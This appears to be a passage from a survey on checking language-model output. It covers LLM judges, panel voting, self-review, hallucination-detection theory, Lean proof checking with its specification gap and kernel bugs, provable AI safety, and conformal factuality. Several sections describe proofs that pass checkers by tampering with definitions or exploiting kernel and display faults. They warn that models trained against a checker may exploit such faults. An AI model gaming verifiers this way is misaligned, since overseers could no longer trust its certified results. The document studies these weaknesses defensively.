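Some reward models score only the final answer, while others score each step of the reasoning. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so software often does it, as V and colleagues describe. The software labels a step as correct if a model continuing from it reaches the right final answer within a fixed number of attempts. It therefore mislabels a bad step when the continuation corrects the error.

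A language model's written verdict is itself sampled text, so the same model can accept an answer once and reject it the next time. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging competition proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent across repeated judgments. Prompt wording affected every model's accuracy.

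### When checking is easier than generating

The case for using a judge is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, a difference called the generation–verification gap. Factoring 8,633 takes trial and error, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to written reasoning, where the writer has to find a chain of valid inferences from the premises to the answer, but the judge only has to check each inference in a given chain.

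A bare fact, such as a person's birthday, comes with no reasoning to check, so a judge without documents has to recognize the fact from its training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. For facts too, then, a model can be better at judging an answer than at producing one.

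The researchers then changed the answers in the training text. The models gave the new answers after that, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and new ones. A judge that had learned of Tanzania's change of capital in this way would accept both Dar es Salaam and Dodoma.

They also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor check the least documented records. They could check better documented records but not state them, and they could do both with the best documented ones. They never fully reached this last stage with lottery numbers. Judges working from memory are therefore least useful for rarely recorded facts, which are also a source of hallucinations under the singleton bound.

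Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer does not solve this problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the reasoning behind a factual answer could mislead the judge.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. Many judges relied on their own knowledge instead, and changes to the prompt did not fix this. Such judges could also override a correct reference that is newer than their training data. References can also be incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers it omits, while judges without one tend to score wrong answers too highly.

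### How well 2026 models judge proofs

A written proof should be well suited to a model judge, because every step is on the page. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdvancedMathBench* with 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Mathematicians had labelled each proof as valid or invalid. The last column of the table gives the precision ceiling if 30% of the proofs are valid.

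| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 40% |

Claude wrote better undergraduate proofs than any other model except GPT-5.5, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs it judged. Leniency is common among small models too. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

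The judge sometimes rejected an invalid proof without finding the mistake. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the share falls to 55.1% if we count only rejections that matched the experts' account of the error.

The proofs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had kept those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Developers have since released stronger models, so the table probably understates how well current judges would do on ordinary proofs.

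Kong and colleagues trained their own judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and some repaired proofs. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favorable. On a held-out set, this system judged proofs better than GPT-5.5. Requiring unanimity makes sense when a judge detects a subtle flaw on only some readings, but it also gives the judge eight chances to reject a valid proof.

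### When more votes lower precision

A panel usually decides by majority. Iyengar derives the condition under which this makes accepted answers less reliable.

Suppose that each answer has its own acceptance rate, q, which is the probability that one call to a judge accepts it. Let T_k be the probability that most of k calls accept a right answer, averaged over right answers, and let F_k be the same for wrong answers. If a share p of samples is right, the precision ceiling is

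p × T_k / (p × T_k + (1 − p) × F_k) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × F_k/T_k)

Only the ratio F_k/T_k depends on the number of calls. The ceiling with k calls is therefore lower than with one call when F_k/T_k > F_1/T_1, which is the same as

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

In words, voting lowers precision if it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than it multiplies right ones.

A majority vote can accept more wrong answers than a single call when judges share errors, because a large panel makes the more likely verdict on each answer nearly certain. In Iyengar's example, a single call has a 75% chance of accepting each of the 60% of wrong answers that are convincing, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. One call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others, or 60%. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers,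 voting does not change that rate. When 40% of the sampled answers are right, the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, falls from 56% with one call to 50% with the panel.

If q had instead been 0.47 for every wrong answer, a large enough panel would have rejected nearly all of them. A judge's average error rate therefore does not predict whether a panel will help.

Accepting more wrong answers does not necessarily make voting harmful either. Suppose the wrong answers stay as in the example, but each call accepts any given right answer with probability 0.6. A large panel then accepts nearly all right answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

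Iyengar tested the condition on data from Weaver, a 2025 release that includes verdicts from eight judge models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
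| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Precision ceiling | Lower on 61% of questions | Higher on 86% of questions |
| Success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 points with 4 samples, +4.8 with 64 |

On MATH-500, a single judge call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. The condition under which voting lowers precision held, but the loss was tiny, since the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. The practical objection to voting here is that it took eight extra calls per answer and brought no improvement.

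A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 samples, about twice the actual gain. The forecast was too high because the error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

The best way to select an answer also differed between the two benchmarks. On MATH-500, returning the answer with the highest Weaver score, which aggregates many weak verifiers, was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when the judges' verdicts selected the answer. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. In some settings, using no judge works best, as with the single software attempts mentioned earlier.

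### Whether newer judges make different mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies is one way to try to avoid shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

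Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ. A panel of k judges is then worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

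*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found the same pattern in models from autumn 2026. It compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. The judges assessed 5,003 text-criterion pairs, with human ratings as the standard. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated Jev's errors.

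This overlap limits how much a second judge can help. The researchers simulated systems in which Jev judged first and passed uncertain cases to another judge. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, these systems beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, though they saved money.

Both studies use human opinion as the "correct" verdict. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and most of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges gave lower ratings than people did. Part of the error the judges share may therefore be a consistent difference from human conventions. This explanation is less plausible for mathematical answers, but most of the judges in Iyengar's data misjudged those too.

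### Models that check their own answers

Shared errors are most likely when a model judges its own work. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati got similar results with GPT-4 in 2024. Unlike many newer models, the models in both studies did not write long reasoning before answering.

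Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open-weight models, some of them trained for reasoning. If a model's accuracy is A, and revision repairs a share R of its wrong answers and spoils a share H of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − A) × R − A × H

If self-review corrects 35% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12.8 percentage points, but one that starts at 95% loses about 0.2. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so self-review can stop helping as models improve.

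Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the 1,319 arithmetic problems, it helped a reasoning model that started with fewer right answers and slightly hurt one that started with more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started with 1,049 right answers, and revision fixed 130 errors and introduced 44. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220, and revision fixed 27 errors and introduced 31, although a length limit cut off much of the model's reasoning.

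More recent models gain from reviewing their own answers, but they still change many correct answers to wrong ones. *SciΠvot* (2026) tested five models on decisions that arise during research projects. The models could reread the project files but received no feedback. Their first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302. A second review can undo some of the gain. The accuracy of one model, Terra, rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fell to 42.7% after the second.

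In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared self-checking with using a separate judge. Small open models answered each mathematics or science problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker examined each one and could overturn the majority. The comparison varied only the checker, keeping the prompt, answers and decision rule the same.

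| Benchmark | Separate, stronger checker | Model checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | +5.0 points | −3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | +5.9 points | −2.3 points |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exams) | +3.5 points | −2.2 points |

The separate checker corrected 148 results and made 4 others wrong. It had already solved some of the problems while the researchers were building the dataset, but it also gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the original problems, which were not filtered this way. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using a separate checker, because this one was also stronger.

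A checker needs strong evidence to overturn a majority vote. Suppose an answer with three of four votes is right 75% of the time and an answer with one vote is right 15% of the time. Their odds of being right are 3 and about 0.18, so the checker should prefer the minority answer only if its evidence is more than 17 times as likely when that answer is right as when it is wrong. A model that approves most of its own reasoning cannot provide evidence this strong.

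Presenting a model's answer as someone else's work may help the model find its errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a study of 14 models without reasoning training. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from elsewhere. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. A new session can remove the cue that the text is the model's own, but it doesn't correct the false information the model has learned. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers about medical images with the authorship hidden. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, and this bias was stronger than their bias toward their own right answers.

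*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models to judge their own solutions made those judgments much more accurate. The models also became better at judging another model's solutions.

### What theory rules out

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game Kleinberg and Mullainathan used for generation. The secret language K is now the set of true statements, which the adversary again reveals one at a time. A detector can check whether the language model would output any given statement. After each step, the detector guesses whether the model ever outputs something outside K. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step on.

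Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed exactly when it could also identify K, the set of true statements, which is usually impossible from true examples alone. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and the candidates for K are "all numbers" and, for every n, "the numbers up to n". The model outputs every number, and an adversary chooses which true examples the detector sees. If the adversary keeps repeating 1 to 100, the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, because K may be "the numbers up to 100". The adversary then adds 101 and waits for the same guess, then adds 102, and so on. Continued forever, this reveals every number, so K is "all numbers" and the model never hallucinated, but the detector guessed wrong infinitely often.

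(The paper's own example uses multiples of an unknown number. Detection is in fact possible there, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number.)

Labelled errors change the result, as they do for generation. If the adversary has to reveal every statement and label it true or false, the detector only needs to check whether the model outputs any of the false ones. This works for every countable list of candidates.

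Neither the impossibility theorem nor the positive theorem closely matches a deployed judge. Both concern whether a model ever errs over unlimited time, whereas a user wants to know whether one answer is wrong. The impossibility theorem covers judges trained only on true examples, so it does not directly apply to the many judges that developers train on labelled errors. The positive theorem requires every false statement to appear eventually with a label, which no real dataset can provide, and it gives no bound on how many labels are enough.

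Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, consider a supervisor who sees only a model's text and has a limited budget for checking it. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The model should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question has the same response probabilities in both cases, so if it responds correctly more than half the time in one case, it must do so less than half the time in the other.

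A model with search could respond differently depending on whether a study exists, but Mason and Anand prove that the supervisor may be unable to teach it to do so. If checking a plausible conclusion takes more resources than are available, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward either way. Adding judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

The theorem applies only when checking a claim is impractical. A judge that can search a bibliographic index can find out whether Yamamoto's study exists, so the theorem does not apply to that judge. It fits private or unrecorded facts better, as well as long reports with too many claims to check. It also covers only fabrications whose text contains no clues that they are false, and in practice the text often does.

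Mason and Anand measured such clues with four small models and 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. They scored each clue by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fabrication as more suspect than a randomly chosen grounded answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Answer length scored 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.28–0.36, because they reported more confidence when fabricating. Entropy, which measures how widely a model's probabilities are spread at each token, scored 0.757, but computing it requires access to those probabilities.

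Checking the longest 30% of answers raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, and checking the 30% with the highest entropy raised it to 90.2%. Entropy failed to flag invented citations because the models wrote them with little uncertainty. When the system looked up citations and used entropy for everything else, accuracy reached 91.8%.

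## Formal proof: what a proof checker certifies

Language models that judge written proofs accept some invalid ones. A proof assistant avoids this problem by requiring authors to write proofs as code, in enough detail for a program to check every step. The best-known AI proofs of late 2026 used Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura created. Isabelle is an older proof assistant.

### How Lean checks a proof

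Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

`theorem apply_rule (P Q : Prop) (h : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := h p`

P and Q stand for any two statements. Given h, a proof that P implies Q, and p, a proof of P, the theorem concludes Q. The proof comes after `:=`. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying h to p gives a proof of Q. To check this, Lean only has to confirm that h takes a proof of P and that p is one. Lean would reject `p h` as a proof because p is not a function.

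Long proofs contain too many steps like this to write by hand. Authors use commands called tactics, which search for the steps, and language models now write whole proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks every step. A faulty tactic or a hallucinating model can waste time, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a false statement. An accepted proof is therefore equally good whether a mathematician wrote it or a model found it on its thousandth attempt. In the formula for sampling with a checker, f is zero, so the precision ceiling is 100%.

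Authors can fill gaps in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean allows with a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof depends on and shows whether it uses `sorry`. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice.

If Lean's kernel and the software and hardware beneath it work correctly, every formal statement the kernel accepts follows from the listed axioms. Lean is the closest thing to a sound verifier for text sampled from a model. It is not complete, because it rejects a correct textbook proof that leaves a step to the reader.

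### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel does not check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the statement, but nobody can prove it, and failing to prove it may lead the author to find the mistake.

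A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice. Suppose the author adds the missing condition that a is positive, but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`:

`theorem flt (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hn : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)`

No natural number is less than zero, so the condition never holds. `Nat.not_lt_zero a` is a library proof that a is not less than zero, and `absurd` derives any conclusion from a statement and its negation. The kernel correctly accepts this one-line proof. The theorem is true, but only because it makes no claim about any actual numbers. Anthropic's formal proof of the real theorem takes 13 million lines.

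The kernel certifies the statement as written, but someone else has to establish that it is the intended one. Sonny demonstrates this specification gap in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny files that all compile. One contains a valid proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks, and rechecking the proof exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three pass every kernel because they tamper with definitions or types, so only someone who reads the statement and the definitions behind it will catch them.

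### How much there is to read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project post estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who saw that the Lean check succeeded could easily assume it covered the conjecture.

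OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so this 13% is not a rate of mistranslation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a smaller audit, which looked for overstated claims about the 26 Lean files behind that website's own "machine-checked" results. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. These counts come from one small site, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is elsewhere.

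How much someone must read to know what a formal proof establishes depends on the definitions in the theorem's statement. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean because Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-checked mathematics, already defines the zeta function. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI models proved the generalized version in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If the kernel accepts those lines, nobody needs to read them to know what they establish.

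Other theorems take many new definitions to state. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. The Xena Project's author had met no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The author considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

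That evidence is of some use, since an error in copying a complicated definition often makes a theorem false, as allowing zero did for Fermat's Last Theorem. But it doesn't rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

Automatic translation also lets people formalize subjects they don't know. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to translate and prove the main result of a paper in financial mathematics, a field in which Traytel claims no expertise. Claude worked for three weeks and produced over 100,000 lines that Isabelle accepted. An Isabelle expert can confirm that the proof is complete, but judging whether the rather complex formal statement matches the paper also requires understanding the finance.

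A second, independent translation of a statement into formal language can help catch errors in the first. In the discussion of *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post about an AI-generated proof, one reader had already formalized the same conjecture without AI. A short piece of connecting code turned the AI's proof into a proof of the reader's version. The two translations are less likely to contain the same typing error than the same misunderstanding.

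In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five others who work on formalization welcome AI's help but warn that formalizing everything quickly and badly would probably do lasting damage. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians formalizing individual papers to learn to read Lean statements, even if a model writes all the code.

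### Faults in the checker

The guarantee also assumes that the kernel is correct, and Lean's was not always correct. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to make it accept any statement. The attack needed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect the recommended method for checking proofs from untrusted sources (Lean, 2026).

A second fault did affect that method. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

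de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to a missing check. In certain definitions nested inside other definitions, the kernel dropped some arguments without checking their types. A wrong argument in that position led to a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows. Lean's ordinary input software would have caught the argument, but the disproof sent its definition directly to the kernel. The developers released a fix within an hour of the report. The fault was in the program and not in the logical theory that the program implements.

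The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, because of an unrelated fault in a version that was a week out of date. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that then breaks down too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is some evidence in favor of a second checker, but the mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they do not show how often a second checker catches errors in ordinary use.

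Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes an error in the function that Lean uses to cut up strings of text. Researchers exploited it to make Lean display check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An honest author is unlikely to run into faults like these by accident. They matter more when developers train a model to produce whatever the kernel accepts, or sample many attempts from a model, because exploiting a fault may be easier than proving a hard theorem.

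In October 2026, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

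Con-leche still depends on its compiler and on the official kernel, which checked the proof of its consistency. To reduce the dependence on one compiler, the developers translated con-leche into Rust, which uses a different one, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A user can now run a proof through all the kernels with one command. If they all accept it, the result can be false only if several programs have faults that make them accept the same invalid proof.

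### What people had to read in the AI proofs of 2026

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of degree d takes values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and those values vary by more than a negligible amount, then some bit is influential, meaning that flipping it changes the value noticeably on average. Under the conjecture, the smallest possible average change may shrink as d grows, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of d.

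A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Lean accepted it. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), four researchers who had recently proved a special case then read the proof and began writing a shorter explanation for experts.

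In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives two reasons for believing the proof before understanding it: it had a Lean certificate, and experts had gone through the argument. The certificate rules out the kind of hidden gap that invalidated an attempted proof some years earlier. The experts could confirm that the theorem was the one people cared about and explain why it is true.

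A Lean certificate does not prevent people from misreading a theorem's implications. This theorem matters for quantum computing because of an older argument by Aaronson and Ambainis, who showed that if the conjecture holds, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about random bits cannot do so with exponentially fewer looks at the bits than an ordinary computer. After the announcement, a widely followed computer scientist posted that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson points out that the proof rules out only one kind of speedup, which most specialists already thought did not exist, and does not affect quantum factoring.

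A proof checker can give readers confidence that a formal statement is a theorem before anyone understands its proof. The results that OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that a Lean certificate existed but that apparently nobody had yet understood the proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

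The invariant subspace problem shows how people check a statement in detail. A Hilbert space is a space, often with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on such a space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that answers no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. A Lean proof accompanies the paper.

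*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recalls that in 2013 two mathematicians announced the opposite answer to Claude's and withdrew it after others found a gap within days. Claude's Lean proof has no gaps and uses only the three standard axioms, and two external checkers accepted its main theorems. But according to Anthropic's own files, no machine compared the Lean statement with the paper's. A separate document lists the differences. For example, the paper obtains the operator as a limit in norm, while the Lean proof obtains it as a limit in a weaker sense.

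*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the small independent site Go Check Yourself, made part of that comparison. The site ran the proof through three kernels, then expanded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had known counterexamples since the 1980s for Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a Lean theorem about Banach spaces would have passed the same kernels without establishing anything new.

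It also removed the word "closed" from the statement. This made the statement false, because every operator maps some subspace into itself if the subspace need not be closed, and the proof failed, as it should. The same test is useful for any formal statement, because if a proof still works after someone makes the claim false, something is wrong with the definitions or the checker.

### Programs that meet a specification

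The same method can prove that a program works for every input, not only the tested ones. In February 2026, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean*, a lecture the following month, that the translation passed the library's tests and that the AI then proved the code correct for every input.

"Correct" again means that the code meets a stated specification. Suppose the specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that copies the file unchanged meets it, even though the file gets no smaller. Requiring compressed files to be smaller than the originals would exclude that program, but this requirement can't apply to every file, because no lossless method shortens them all. A proof of the original specification also doesn't cover the program's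 running time, its memory use or whether it leaks private data. Each of these requires its own formal statement, and some also require a model of the hardware.

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026), of the company Ascendr, applies Lean to the software around a language model instead of the model's text. One example is a medical tool that splits a recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support from its documents. One claim is that the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range for a drug. The drug's label contradicts this claim, but a score that counts only support does not reveal the contradiction.

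In Koomullil's design, a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted, both or neither. Software adds up the weights of the claims labeled contradicted or both, and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Another part of the system lets an agent act only if the action meets written conditions. Lean certifies these calculations but not the labels or the choice of conditions.

| Inside the trusted part: Lean checks it | Outside: the certificate assumes it |
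|---|---|
| The total for contradicted claims is correct | The model split the answer into claims correctly |
| The software blocks every answer above the threshold | The model recognized support and contradiction correctly |
| The agent's action meets the written conditions | The written conditions exclude every unsafe action |

Each assumption about a model's or person's judgment appears by name in the list of axioms, so a user can see what the certificate depends on. In a test on factual questions, the system caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of those other answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over earlier rounds of this test, so a new dataset would give a better estimate of the system's accuracy.

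When agents worked on files in a sandbox, the Lean-checked conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The other third got through the Lean check because the conditions did not cover them, even though the proofs were correct. The design also cannot catch an error that stays the same across samples and agrees with corrupted documents.

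### What a proof checker cannot settle

A kernel checks a finite proof that someone has already written, but no program can always find a proof or establish that none exists. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic, and explicit enough for a program to list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Rice's theorem sets a similar limit on deciding what programs do, although people can still verify many individual programs.

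These results limit how often a system can give an answer, but they do not weaken the guarantee for statements the kernel accepts. If a model fails to find a proof in a million attempts, the statement may be false, true but unprovable from the axioms, or provable but hard to prove.

Lean's axioms include no facts about Tanzania, so to prove anything about its capital, someone has to add a premise such as `capital tanzania = dodoma`. If the premise is out of date, the kernel still accepts a valid proof of the wrong answer. The proof has an advantage over ordinary generated text because `#print axioms` lists the premise, so a reader knows which claim to look up.

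### Whether proofs can make AI systems safe

Some researchers want to use proofs to limit what AI systems do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

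Proofs are attractive because they cover every situation the world model allows. People could then use a powerful AI system they do not trust, because it would have to supply a proof with each plan, and a simple checker would reject any plan without a valid one.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that such proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof that a machine will not harm anyone is only as reliable as its model of the machine and the people around it. Dickson argues that for the threats that worry people most, nobody has an accurate enough model or could collect the measurements it would need. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the equipment to check that it still matched the system described in the proof.

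One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and the model assumes only that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 20 and 60 points. If the patient's reading is 200, a proof can show that two units will not lower it below 80, for any effect in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees that the probability of harm is below some limit, so the model does not have to predict exactly what will happen.

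A wider range is more cautious, but it makes fewer doses provably safe. It also covers only the effects that someone thought to include. If the model leaves out exercise and the patient goes for a run, blood sugar may fall below 80 even though the proof contains no error. Dickson's objection is therefore weakest for narrow tasks with well-understood physics and strongest for systems that deal with people in open-ended ways.

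One practical obstacle was that people could never write proofs of the necessary length, and the AI proofs of 2026 remove much of it. They do little to resolve Dickson's objection, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis requires no measurements of the world.

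## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

A proof checker can't verify a biography, because nobody can write a formal specification of a true one. Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee for ordinary text. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and labelled examples determine how cautious the system must be to stay within that rate on average.

### Deleting claims that score too low

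Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply this idea by removing doubtful claims from an answer. They first calibrate the system:

1. A language model answers a set of questions, and software splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. People label each claim right or wrong.
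4. For each answer, the software finds the lowest threshold that leaves no wrong claim when it keeps only the claims scoring above it.
5. The software sorts these thresholds and picks one near the top.

The system splits and scores each new answer the same way. It keeps only the claims that score above the chosen threshold, and a language model joins them into prose.

Suppose one calibration answer contains these claims, with invented scores:

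| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma | 0.9 | right |
| Dodoma is in the center of the country | 0.7 | right |
| Parliament moved there in 1985 | 0.6 | wrong |
| Tanzania borders Kenya | 0.5 | right |

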